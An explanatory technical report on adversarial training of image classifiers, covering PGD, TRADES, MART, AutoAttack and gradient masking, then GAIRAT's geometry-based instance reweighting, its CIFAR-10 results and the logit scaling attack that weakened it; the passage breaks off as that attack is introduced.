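# Instance-reweighted adversarial training and its collapse under stronger attacks

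## Adversarial training and the attacks that measure it

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, with a change too small for a person to notice that makes a classifier put it in the wrong class. Adversarial training makes a classifier harder to fool by generating these examples as the network learns and training it on them with their correct labels. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, 10,000 of them for testing.

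Instance-reweighted adversarial training is a later variant that gives each training image's loss its own weight, with larger weights for images near the border between two classes. The best-known version, GAIRAT, comes from *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020). GAIRAT did much better than ordinary adversarial training against the kind of attack used in its own training, but worse against some others. Understanding why requires knowing what each attack computes.

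### Logits, losses and the perturbation budget

A network that sorts images into $K$ classes produces $K$ raw scores, the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$, and predicts the class with the largest one. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss measures how badly those probabilities fit the true class $y$:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},\qquad \mathrm{CE}(x,y)=-\log p_y .$$

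If a model gives four classes the logits 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the first class is correct, the probabilities are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, and the loss is 0.44. The logit margin, which is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit, is 1. The prediction is correct when the margin is positive and wrong when it is negative. Training minimizes the loss and most attacks try to maximize it, but a higher loss does not always make the margin negative.

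The perturbation budget ε is the largest change an attack may make to any pixel value. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255 or 0.031, about three per cent of the range. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after an attack within that budget. It depends on the attack as well as the network, so a reported figure means little unless the attack is specified.

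### The minimax objective and PGD

The later methods all start from an objective that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) set out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. For $n$ training images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, and network parameters θ, it reads

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathrm{CE}_\theta(x_i',y_i).$$

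The inner maximization is an attack that searches all versions $x_i'$ of an image within the budget for the one with the highest loss. The outer minimization is ordinary training on the images the attack finds. If the inner search were exact and the resulting loss small enough, no change within the budget could fool the network on that image.

No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which repeats the step

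$$x^{(t+1)}=\Pi_\epsilon\!\left(x^{(t)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(x^{(t)},y)\right)\right).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x\mathrm{CE}$ gives, for every pixel value, the direction of change that raises the loss. The sign function keeps only this direction, so each pixel value moves by the step size α however small its gradient is, unless the gradient is exactly zero. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ then clips each pixel value to within ε of its value in the original image. The search usually begins at a random point within the budget.

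Training takes a few such steps for each image (seven in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Mądry and colleagues, ten in GAIRAT's), and the optimiser then adjusts θ to lower the loss at the point the search reached. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions and exact maxima. Neither condition holds here, but the training loss still fell steadily.

To test whether the inner search was good enough, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that a network robust to PGD would be robust to any attack that relies on gradients alone. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, 45.8% after 20 steps of PGD, and 46.8% after 30 steps of an attack with a different loss. For ordinary adversarial training, then, changing the loss seemed to change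 accuracy by only about one percentage point. But the restarts tested how high the cross-entropy could go on these particular networks, so they are weaker evidence about other losses or networks trained differently.

Adversarially trained networks also often get worse late in training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that after the first cut in the learning rate, the error on attacked test images dips briefly and then climbs, even as the loss on attacked training images keeps falling. This pattern is known as robust overfitting, and because of it many papers report results for both the best and the last checkpoint of each method.

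### TRADES and MART

Two relatives of this objective turn up in nearly every comparison. The first, TRADES, comes from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split the robust error into the images that a network gets wrong without any attack and those that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, the border where its prediction changes. Each part then receives its own term. In the notation of later papers,

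$$\mathrm{CE}(x,y)+\beta\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they agree. The first term rewards accuracy on clean images. The second penalises any change in the output under attack and does not use the label. The divergence and its gradient are both zero at $x'=x$, so the search has to start from a slightly perturbed copy or it would never move.

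The coefficient β controls the trade-off between the two aims. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 1 to 6 on a large network, clean accuracy fell from 88.64% to 84.92%, while accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 49.14% to 56.61%.

MART grew out of an experiment on training images that a network misclassifies even before anyone perturbs them. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, took a small network with 87% training accuracy and retrained it while leaving the misclassified 13% unperturbed. Robustness on the test set dropped sharply. When they instead left an equal number of correctly classified images unperturbed, it hardly changed. Their objective accordingly leans on the misclassified images:

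$$-\log p_y(x')-\log\!\Big(1-\max_{k\ne y}p_k(x')\Big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big).$$

Here $x'$ comes from ordinary PGD on the cross-entropy. The first term is that same cross-entropy, and the second is a penalty that grows when any single wrong class gains probability. The constant λ scales the KL term, whose last factor is small for an image the network classifies confidently and correctly (0.1 when $p_y(x)$ is 0.9) and large for one it gets wrong (0.8 when $p_y(x)$ is 0.2). MART thus already weights examples unequally, but only in the KL term, and the cross-entropy on the attacked image has the same weight for every example.

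### Attacks that climb the cross-entropy

The most common test is PGD-20, which is PGD with 20 steps. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* uses a budget of 0.031, a step size of a quarter of the budget, and a random starting point. Together, the 20 steps add up to five times the budget, enough to cross the permitted region more than twice.

The same paper also uses a heavier attack, PGD+, which takes 40 steps of size 0.01 from each of five random starts, for a total of 200 steps per image. Adding restarts can lower the measured accuracy. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues measured 93.2% accuracy for their own network after 40 steps from one start, 90.4% with 20 starts, and 89.3% when they also lengthened each run to 100 steps. PGD+ searches more thoroughly than PGD-20, but it tries to maximize the same cross-entropy loss, so it shares any flaws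 that come from using that loss.

What can go wrong is visible in the gradient:

$$\nabla_x\mathrm{CE}=(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i .$$

Every coefficient on the right shrinks to zero as the network becomes certain of the true class. Multiplying all the logits by a constant greater than 1 raises that certainty without changing any prediction. Multiplying the logits of the earlier example by 10 raises the true class's probability from 0.64 to 0.99995. Multiplying them by 200 lowers the nearest rival's probability to about $10^{-87}$, far below the smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can hold. The computed gradient and its sign are then exactly zero, so PGD stays where it started, even though the network may be as easy to fool on this image as before.

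This happens with real networks. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) examines Atzmon and colleagues' CIFAR-10 defence, whose gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. PGD was ineffective against it, but dividing the logits by a constant made the same attack's estimate of its robustness much more accurate. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) rescales the logits of a TRADES network by factors from a thousandth to a thousand. This markedly changed the network's measured accuracy under PGD, although its predictions on any given input stayed the same.

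### Margin losses and an automatic step size

One remedy is to attack the margin directly. The CW loss, after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, is the logit margin with its sign reversed:

$$\mathrm{CW}(x,y)=-z_y+\max_{i\ne y}z_i .$$

This loss is −1 in the four-class example and turns positive exactly when the prediction becomes wrong. It also focuses on the highest-scoring wrong class, whereas cross-entropy weights all the wrong classes by their probabilities. In the robustness papers, a "CW attack" generally means PGD with this loss in place of cross-entropy.

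The CW loss still grows and shrinks with the scale of the logits, so Croce and Hein pointed out that an extreme rescaling could in principle defeat it as well. They proposed the difference of logits ratio, or DLR, loss:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}},$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Since numerator and denominator scale together, the constant cancels. The example gives −(2−1)/(2−0) = −0.5, and multiplying every logit by 10 gives −(20−10)/(20−0), again −0.5. The third-largest logit appears for a reason: with the second-largest in its place, the ratio would equal −1 for every correctly classified image and there would be nothing to climb. As it stands, the loss lies between −1 and 0 while the prediction is right and is positive only when it is wrong.

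A second weakness of PGD is its fixed step size, because a poor choice can make a defence look stronger than it is. Auto-PGD (APGD), from the same paper, adjusts the step size automatically, so the user sets only the number of iterations. It starts with a step of 2ε and, in a 100-iteration run, checks progress at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the moves since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, it returns to the best point it has found. Each move also includes a quarter of the previous one as momentum.

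Across 43 networks, APGD reduced average robust accuracy to 54.00% with the cross-entropy loss, 49.46% with the CW loss and 48.53% with the DLR loss (lower means a stronger attack). On individual networks, though, the attack with CW was up to 21 points weaker than with DLR and never more than 5 points stronger, which is the main argument for preferring DLR as a default.

### AutoAttack

No single attack was best everywhere, so Croce and Hein combined four into a fixed test that they called AutoAttack:

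- APGD on the cross-entropy, with one run of 100 iterations.
- APGD on a targeted version of the DLR loss, with 100 iterations for each of nine target classes. On CIFAR-10 that covers every wrong class. For a target $t$ the loss is $-(z_y-z_t)/\big(z_{\pi_1}-(z_{\pi_3}+z_{\pi_4})/2\big)$.
- FAB, also with nine target classes, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. It succeeds if that perturbation fits the budget.
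- Square Attack, a random search that sees only the network's output scores and uses no gradients, with 5,000 queries per image.

The settings are the same for every network, so evaluators don't have to tune the test and can't weaken it by tuning it badly. An image counts as robust only if the network still classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

Let $S_1,\dots,S_4$ be the sets of test images that survive each component attack. Under that rule, AutoAttack counts only the images in $S_1\cap S_2\cap S_3\cap S_4$, which cannot be larger than any of the four sets. AutoAttack accuracy is therefore at most the lowest component accuracy, and it is strictly lower when another component breaks an image that survives the strongest one.

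The following figures, from Croce and Hein, are the percentages of CIFAR-10 test images that five networks still classified correctly. The networks use ordinary adversarial training, TRADES, a defence by Atzmon and colleagues, one by Xiao and colleagues, and one of two by Pang and colleagues.

| Network | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
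| Adversarial training | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| TRADES | 84.92 | 55.28 | 53.10 | 53.45 | 59.43 | 53.08 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |

For ordinary adversarial training, the three gradient-based attacks agree to within half a point. The ensemble gains 0.24 points over the best of them, or 24 images out of 10,000. The attacks disagree much more on the networks in the lower rows. The network from Pang and colleagues would be the most robust of the five by a wide margin if judged by the cross-entropy attack alone, but the DLR attack succeeded on every image. FAB found no adversarial examples for the network from Xiao and colleagues, while Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced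 its accuracy to 20.44%.

For 48 of 49 networks without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 of them it was more than ten points lower.

### Why every attack gives only an upper bound

The quantity that people would like to know is the share of test images for which no perturbation within the budget causes a mistake. Zhang and colleagues define robust error in just this way, by the existence of a misclassified point, whether or not any attack can find it. An image that is robust in this sense survives every attack, so it belongs to every surviving set. Hence

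$$\text{true robust accuracy}\ \le\ \text{AutoAttack accuracy}\ \le\ \text{accuracy under any one component}.$$

A successful attack produces a perturbation that anyone can check, but a failed attack means either that no such perturbation exists or that the search missed it. The accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these cases. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes the resulting asymmetry, in which a single working attack refutes a defence, while a defender has to show that no attack can work.

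AutoAttack can also overestimate robust accuracy. The chain of inequalities covers only its own four components, so it does not guarantee that AutoAttack is at least as strong as an attack outside the ensemble. For a defence by Qin and colleagues, robust accuracy was 52.84% under AutoAttack and 52.81% in the original evaluation, which used a variant of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations. The difference of 0.03 points is trivial, but it shows that AutoAttack does not always reach the true value.

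A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a proof. Croce and Hein mention an MNIST network with a verified robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. AutoAttack gave an upper bound of 93.96%, so the true value is between the two. In 2020, provable methods could not yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large perturbation budgets, and only upper bounds are available for the networks discussed in this report.

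Accuracy under an attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, which is a bigger problem when comparing methods than when reporting a single figure. If one network scores 57% under PGD-20 and another scores 52%, the first may still have the lower true robust accuracy. The ranking is reliable only if the attack overestimates robust accuracy by about the same amount for both networks.

Gradient masking can make a gradient-based attack fall short on one network and not on another. Athalye and colleagues, who take the term from Papernot and colleagues, say that a defence causes gradient masking if it "does not have useful gradients" for generating adversarial examples. Adversarial examples still exist within the perturbation budget, but following the gradient does not lead to them. The vanishing cross-entropy gradient of an over-confident network is a simple case.

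They reserve a narrower term, obfuscated gradients, for defences whose design makes masking inevitable because it uses operations with no usable derivative, randomness at test time, or computations so deep that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, seven relied on this effect. New attacks broke six completely and one partially. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the other two and kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

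Athalye and colleagues note that training can also produce a network whose gradients point the wrong way. Masking can therefore occur even when nobody intended it and the network has no unusual components.

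## How GAIRAT weights training examples, and what it reported

GAIRAT adds nothing unusual to the network. It keeps the PGD attack and the cross-entropy loss of ordinary adversarial training, and changes only how much each training image counts when the optimiser updates the parameters. Jingfeng Zhang, Jianing Zhu and four colleagues presented it in *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, which ICLR selected for an oral presentation in 2021. (Jingfeng Zhang is not the Zhang of TRADES.)

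"Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training" argues that networks lack the capacity to fit every attacked image, that images far from the decision boundary come to dominate training at the expense of those near it, and that the size of the loss no longer indicates which images matter. Its experiments support some of these claims better than others.

### Do networks run out of capacity?

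ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, can fit the CIFAR-10 training images completely when they are unperturbed. Attacked images are much harder to fit. Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues trained networks of several sizes for 100 epochs (passes through the training set) with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and the error on attacked training images hardly reached zero. Much larger networks lowered it only by a small constant factor. With ResNet-18, they then varied the budget from 1/255 to 16/255. The error rose markedly with the budget, and at 16/255 the network had trouble fitting even the clean images.

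The GAIRAT paper's explanation is that adversarial training makes the network give the same answer throughout a neighbourhood of each image, and that this neighbourhood is huge. The paper gives its volume as $(1+\epsilon)^d$ for an image with $d$ pixel values, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. This formula is loose, because a box that extends $\epsilon$ to either side of a point in each dimension has volume $(2\epsilon)^d$, which is tiny at these perturbation budgets. The number of corners of the box, $2^d$, does grow exponentially with $d$ and may better reflect the burden on the network.

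The networks in these experiments did not fit the attacked images in 100 epochs, but this does not show that they could not. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) showed that deep networks have enough capacity to memorise attacked training images even when the labels are completely random, although some training algorithms fail to converge on that task. They also cite an earlier result by Schmidt and colleagues, who reached almost 100% accuracy on attacked training images but did far worse on test images. A lack of capacity, in the strict sense, therefore does not seem to explain why the networks failed to fit the attacked images.

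In one of GAIRAT's own side experiments, a small network with six convolutional and two fully connected layers had less severe robust overfitting than ResNet-18. This also fits poorly with the argument that a shortage of capacity drives the problem, since the smaller network would then be expected to have more of it.

### Guarded and attackable images

The next step, which does not depend on a strict capacity limit, separates images by how easily they can be attacked. Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues call an image "attackable" if PGD can push it across the decision boundary in a few steps, and "guarded" if PGD needs many steps or fails. They took a ResNet-18 after 30 epochs of adversarial training, sampled 1,000 training images per class, and counted how many PGD steps each image withstood. They then projected the network's ten logits onto two dimensions and plotted pairs of classes. Attackable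 images generally lay near the border between the two clusters, and guarded ones lay farther away. Cats and dogs overlapped more than cats and ships. The plots are indirect evidence of how large a perturbation each image can take, because they show positions among the network's outputs, while an attack changes pixel values.

The balance between the two kinds of image shifts during training. The GAIRAT paper reports a 100-epoch run of ordinary adversarial training in which the learning rate, which sets the size of the optimiser's updates, was divided by ten at epochs 30 and 60. The mean and median number of attack steps that the 50,000 training images withstood rose throughout, with a sudden jump at epoch 30. Robust overfitting began after the same cut. The paper's interpretation is that the network already classifies most of the attacked images correctly from then on, so training on them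 reinforces what it knows and leaves little room for the minority it gets wrong.

The timing alone proves little, since both changes follow the same cut in the learning rate. Stronger evidence comes from a repeat of the run in which guarded images got small weights from epoch 31 onward. The error on attacked test images fell below that of ordinary training, while the error on attacked training images rose above it, so the gap between training and test shrank, at least under PGD-20. This happened with both a smoothly decreasing weight function and a stepwise one.

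A further experiment used friendly adversarial training (FAT), an earlier method from some of the same researchers that stops the attack at or soon after the first mistake. With few extra steps after that mistake, FAT improved robustness slowly and did not overfit. Adding GAIRAT's weights in this setting neither helped nor hurt. The account predicts this, because the guarded images have not yet become numerous enough to dominate training.

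The GAIRAT paper also tracked the average size of the loss gradient at attacked test images as a measure of how sharply the boundary curves. In ordinary training, this gradient jumped each time the learning rate was cut, which the paper interpreted as the boundary curving more sharply. But rescaling the logits changes the gradient without moving the boundary, so the jump is hard to interpret.

### Which images cause robust overfitting?

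Other researchers have tested the idea more directly by leaving images out, and their results conflict. In *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) trained a variant of ResNet-18 without the images whose loss under attack was small, and robust overfitting disappeared. When they instead removed large-loss images at epoch 100, just before overfitting normally begins, the overfitting remained strong. Most of the harm came from images whose loss became small only after the learning rate fell. These findings favour GAIRAT, which gives less weight to images that the network already handles well.

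Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They ranked CIFAR-10 images by their average loss under attack throughout training. A network trained on the 10,000 easiest images showed no robust overfitting. Training on the 10,000 hardest failed, with worse overfitting than on 10,000 random images. When they trained on the full set and tracked groups of images by difficulty, the loss on the hard groups fell fastest late in training, just as the error on attacked test images was rising. They note that GAIRAT gives its largest weights to hard images, and count its later failure against other attacks as support for their own view. This support is weak, since GAIRAT could have failed for an unrelated reason.

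More recent evidence also points to the hard images. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed the 10,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images from training, and accuracy under adaptive auto attack, a strong automated test, rose from 51.80% to 53.36%. Removing the 10,000 easiest lowered it to 49.71%. They attribute this to the network memorising the hard images. A network trained with the 5,000 hardest images could reach 100% accuracy on them under attack, while one trained without them scored 0% on them.

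The choice of attack also mattered in a milder version of the experiment, in which Lee and colleagues pruned only the hardest tenth of the images. Accuracy rose from 51.80% to 52.56% under adaptive auto attack but fell from 56.44% to 56.18% under PGD, so the hard images would have seemed slightly useful if judged by PGD alone.

Part of the conflict may come from how each group defines a hard image. Yu and colleagues sorted images by their current loss, Liu and colleagues averaged the loss over the whole run, and Lee and colleagues added up mistakes during training. Suppose a network gets an image wrong for 100 epochs and then memorises it once the learning rate falls. The image is hard on average, but its current loss is small. Such images could cause the problem in all three studies.

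GAIRAT would give such an image full weight for as long as the network gets it wrong, which encourages the memorisation that Lee and colleagues describe. Once the network resists the attack on the image, the weight would drop almost to zero, which is closer to what Yu and colleagues recommend based on their ablations. The net effect on robustness has to be determined by experiment.

### The blocking effect, and older ways to favour hard examples

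Giving more influence to examples near the boundary is an old idea in machine learning. In a support vector machine, the examples closest to the boundary determine where it lies, and correctly classified examples beyond the margin contribute no loss. AdaBoost trains a series of classifiers, each with more weight on the examples that earlier ones misclassified. Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy by a power of $1-p_y$, so confident correct predictions count for less.

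Plain cross-entropy already does something similar without added weights. The gradient of this loss with respect to the true-class logit has magnitude $1-p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model assigns to the true class. This magnitude is 0.05 for an image with $p_y = 0.95$ and 0.7 for one with $p_y = 0.3$, so the second image's gradient is 14 times as large.

Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues argue that adversarial training disrupts this natural ordering. A network that trains on loss-maximising images learns to prevent large losses, so the loss becomes a less reliable way to tell important images from unimportant ones. They call this the blocking effect, and because of it they use the number of attack steps instead of the loss to decide which images are hard.

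The GAIRAT paper did not measure this. Yu and colleagues' figures are evidence against a strong version of the claim. At small budgets most training losses are small, but at larger ones, including the usual 8/255, a considerable share of the images have small losses and a considerable share have large ones. The loss evidently still separates images at the budget that GAIRAT uses. Testing whether it picks out the right ones would take a direct comparison between loss-based weights and weights based on attack steps. The closest experiment in the GAIRAT paper is a variant of MART in which step-based weights replaced the confidence factor $1-p_y(x)$ on the KL term, and this made little difference.

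### Counting the geometry value κ

GAIRAT's objective is the one that Mądry and colleagues proposed, with a weight in front of each loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\omega(x_i,y_i)\,\mathrm{CE}_\theta(x_i',y_i),\qquad \omega\ge 0,\quad \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\omega(x_i,y_i)=1.$$

The attack that produces $x_i'$ does not change. For images that the network classifies correctly, the weight may never increase with distance from the decision boundary. No exact distance is available for a deep network, so GAIRAT uses the geometry value κ, the number of PGD steps needed to cause a mistake. The procedure for one image, with $K=10$ steps, is this:

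1. Start from the clean image and set κ to 0.
2. If the network classifies the current version correctly, add 1 to κ.
3. Take one PGD step.
4. Repeat the check and the step until PGD has taken ten steps.

An image that the network gets wrong without any attack normally has κ = 0. If the first mistake comes after the third step and the prediction stays wrong, κ is 3. The loop never checks the result of the tenth step, so κ = 10 covers both images that fail only after that step and images that never fail. The loop also keeps running after a mistake, so the network still trains on the output of a full ten-step attack. If the prediction changes back to the correct class during the attack, κ increases again. Counting κ adds almost no computation, because PGD already runs the network at every step.

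GAIRAT gives a large weight to every image that the network misclassifies even without an attack, however far the image lies from the decision boundary. Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues note that those far on the wrong side could instead be discarded as outliers. Giving them a large weight is a drawback if their labels are wrong, and Liu and colleagues found ambiguous and even mislabelled pictures among the hardest images in CIFAR-10. If a cat is labelled as a dog and the network persistently recognises it as a cat, the image has κ = 0 and its false label gets the maximum weight.

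### From κ to a weight

How to choose the best weight function is an open question, as the paper acknowledges. Its main experiments use

$$\omega=\frac{1+\tanh\!\big(\lambda+5\,(1-2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}.$$

The hyperbolic tangent runs from −1 to 1, so ω runs from 0 to 1. The identity $(1+\tanh u)/2 = 1/(1+e^{-2u})$ makes the shape easier to see. With $K=10$ and λ = 0, the formula becomes

$$\omega=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,2\kappa-10}}.$$

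The weight is close to 1 for small κ and exactly one half at κ = 5. It then falls steeply, and at the largest values of κ each further step that an image withstands divides its weight by about $e^2$, or 7.4. The paper also tests a gentler sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-(\lambda+5(1-2\kappa/K))})$, and a straight line, $1-\kappa/(K+1)$. Their values before normalisation are as follows.

| κ | tanh, λ = 0 | tanh, λ = −1 | sigmoid, λ = 0 | linear |
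|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99995 | 0.9997 | 0.993 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.55 |
| 7 | 0.018 | 0.0025 | 0.119 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.000006 | 0.0067 | 0.09 |
| Largest weight ÷ smallest | 22,026 | about 163,000 | 148 | 11 |

With λ = 0, the ratio between the largest and smallest weights is exactly $e^{10}$. GAIRAT therefore nearly discards an image with κ = 10, although its weight is never zero. The factor of 14 from cross-entropy in the earlier example is much smaller, and GAIRAT's weights apply in addition to it.

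Lowering λ to −1 moves the curve one step to the left. An image's weight now falls to one half when it withstands four steps instead of five, and the weight of an image with κ = 5 drops from 0.5 to 0.12. Raising λ has the opposite effect. As λ goes to infinity, every weight approaches 1 and GAIRAT becomes ordinary adversarial training.

### One batch, worked through

The optimiser handles training images in small batches. Within each batch, GAIRAT divides every weight by the sum of the weights, so that the shares add up to 1. Take a batch of eight images with κ values of 0, 3, 5, 7, 10, 10, 10 and 10. With λ = 0 the raw weights add up to 2.500, and the shares are these:

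| Image | Ordinary training | GAIRAT, λ = 0 | GAIRAT, λ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| κ = 0 | 12.5% | 40.0% | 49.9% |
| κ = 3 | 12.5% | 39.3% | 44.0% |
| κ = 5 | 12.5% | 20.0% | 6.0% |
| κ = 7 | 12.5% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| κ = 10 (each of four) | 12.5% | 0.002% | 0.0003% |

Four of the eight images in the batch have κ = 10, and together they receive less than 0.01% of the weight. With λ = 0, three images account for 99.3% of the update, and with λ = −1, two images account for almost 94%.

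The normalisation also makes an image's weight depend on the other images in its batch. If all eight images had κ = 10, each would receive 12.5% of the weight, as in ordinary training. In a batch of 128 with one image at κ = 0 and the rest at κ = 10, that one image would receive 99.4%. If it were mislabelled, the update would be based almost entirely on the wrong label.

Early in training, the network is still inaccurate, so κ is a poor guide to where the decision boundary will end up. GAIRAT therefore begins with a burn-in period of ordinary adversarial training, in which all examples have equal weight. In the main experiments, this period lasts for the first 60 of 120 epochs and ends when the learning rate is first cut.

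### The reported results on CIFAR-10

For their main comparison, Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues trained WRN-32-10, a Wide ResNet with 32 layers, each ten times the standard width. They compared ordinary adversarial training (AT), FAT, GAIRAT, and GAIR-FAT, which combines GAIRAT and FAT. The training attack used a step size of 0.007, and λ was 0. They ran each method with five random seeds and reported medians.

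"Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training" evaluated two checkpoints, or saved copies of the network, from each run. The "last" checkpoint comes from epoch 120. The "best" checkpoint is the one with the highest PGD-20 accuracy between epochs 59 and 100. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Best: clean | Best: PGD-20 | Best: PGD+ | Last: clean | Last: PGD-20 | Last: PGD+ |
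|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 86.92 | 51.96 | 51.28 | 86.62 | 46.73 | 46.08 |
| FAT | 89.16 | 51.24 | 46.14 | 88.18 | 46.79 | 45.80 |
| GAIRAT | 85.75 | 57.81 | 55.61 | 85.49 | 53.76 | 50.32 |
| GAIR-FAT | 88.59 | 56.21 | 53.50 | 88.44 | 50.64 | 47.51 |

At the best checkpoint, GAIRAT gained 5.85 points over ordinary training under PGD-20 and 4.33 points under PGD+, and lost 1.17 points on clean images. Variation between seeds cannot explain the robustness gains, since the standard deviations of GAIRAT's robust accuracies were only 0.54 and 0.61 points. GAIR-FAT beat ordinary training on all three measures. Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues conjectured from this that a trade-off between robustness and accuracy is not inevitable.

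Comparing best checkpoints is the harder test for a new method, because *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* had shown that choosing an earlier checkpoint could by itself bring the original PGD training level with the state of the art. GAIRAT still gains almost six points in this comparison. The checkpoints were selected using the test images, which slightly inflates every method's result. The paper concedes that a separate validation set would have been cleaner, but using one would hardly have changed a gap that large.

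However, switching from PGD-20 to the heavier PGD+ attack lowered GAIRAT's accuracy more than that of ordinary adversarial training (AT). At the best checkpoint, accuracy fell by 2.20 points for GAIRAT and 0.68 for AT. At the last checkpoint, it fell by 3.44 points for GAIRAT and 0.65 for AT. Some of GAIRAT's advantage under PGD-20 came from images on which 20 steps from a single start were not enough to cause a misclassification.

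GAIRAT's results on robust overfitting are also less favourable under PGD+. Between the best and the last checkpoint, its accuracy fell by 4.05 points under PGD-20, compared with 5.23 for ordinary training. Under PGD+, it fell by 5.29 points, compared with 5.20 for ordinary training. GAIRAT did reach its best checkpoint later, at epoch 90 or 92 instead of 60 or 61.

### What happened when the settings changed

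The ablations, which vary one setting at a time, use ResNet-18 and PGD-20. All three weight functions lowered clean accuracy by similar amounts. The tanh function, which is by far the steepest of the three, gave the highest accuracy under attack. Within that function, a smaller λ, which takes even more weight away from guarded images, further raised PGD-20 accuracy and further lowered clean accuracy. Every value of λ tested did better than ordinary training.

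The length of the burn-in period had a similar effect. All examples have equal weight during burn-in, so a 100-epoch burn-in in a 100-epoch run would remove the reweighting entirely. A shorter burn-in significantly improved accuracy under PGD-20 but slightly reduced it on clean images. A longer one slightly improved accuracy under PGD-20 without reducing it on clean images.

GAIRAT also kept its PGD-20 advantage with the small eight-layer network, with VGG-13 (an older 13-layer design), and under several learning-rate schedules. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, it also improved accuracy on clean images, because ordinary adversarial training had begun to overfit on those. Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues applied the weights to other training methods and named the results GAIR-TRADES, GAIR-MART and GAIR-RST.

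Nearly all of these comparisons use attacks that maximize the cross-entropy loss, the same loss PGD maximizes when GAIRAT counts κ. Under these attacks, robustness improved as the weights became more unequal. In the appendix on weight functions, however, the paper mentions that a CW attack reduced the accuracy of both GAIRAT and ordinary training to around 40%.

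## The logit scaling attack on GAIRAT

GAIRAT's drop in accuracy under the CW attack suggested that its robustness depended on the loss the attacker chose. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (March 2021), Hitaj, Masi and colleagues made an even smaller change to the attack. They kept PGD and the cross-entropy loss but multiplied the network's logits by 10 before the softmax, which lowered GAIRAT's accuracy by about ten points.

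### The attack and its results

The logit scaling attack is PGD with one extra constant. At each step, the attacker computes the cross-entropy from αz instead of the logits z, where α is a positive number. (Earlier, α denoted PGD's step size, which does not change here.) The scaling affects the attacker's search but not the network's predictions.

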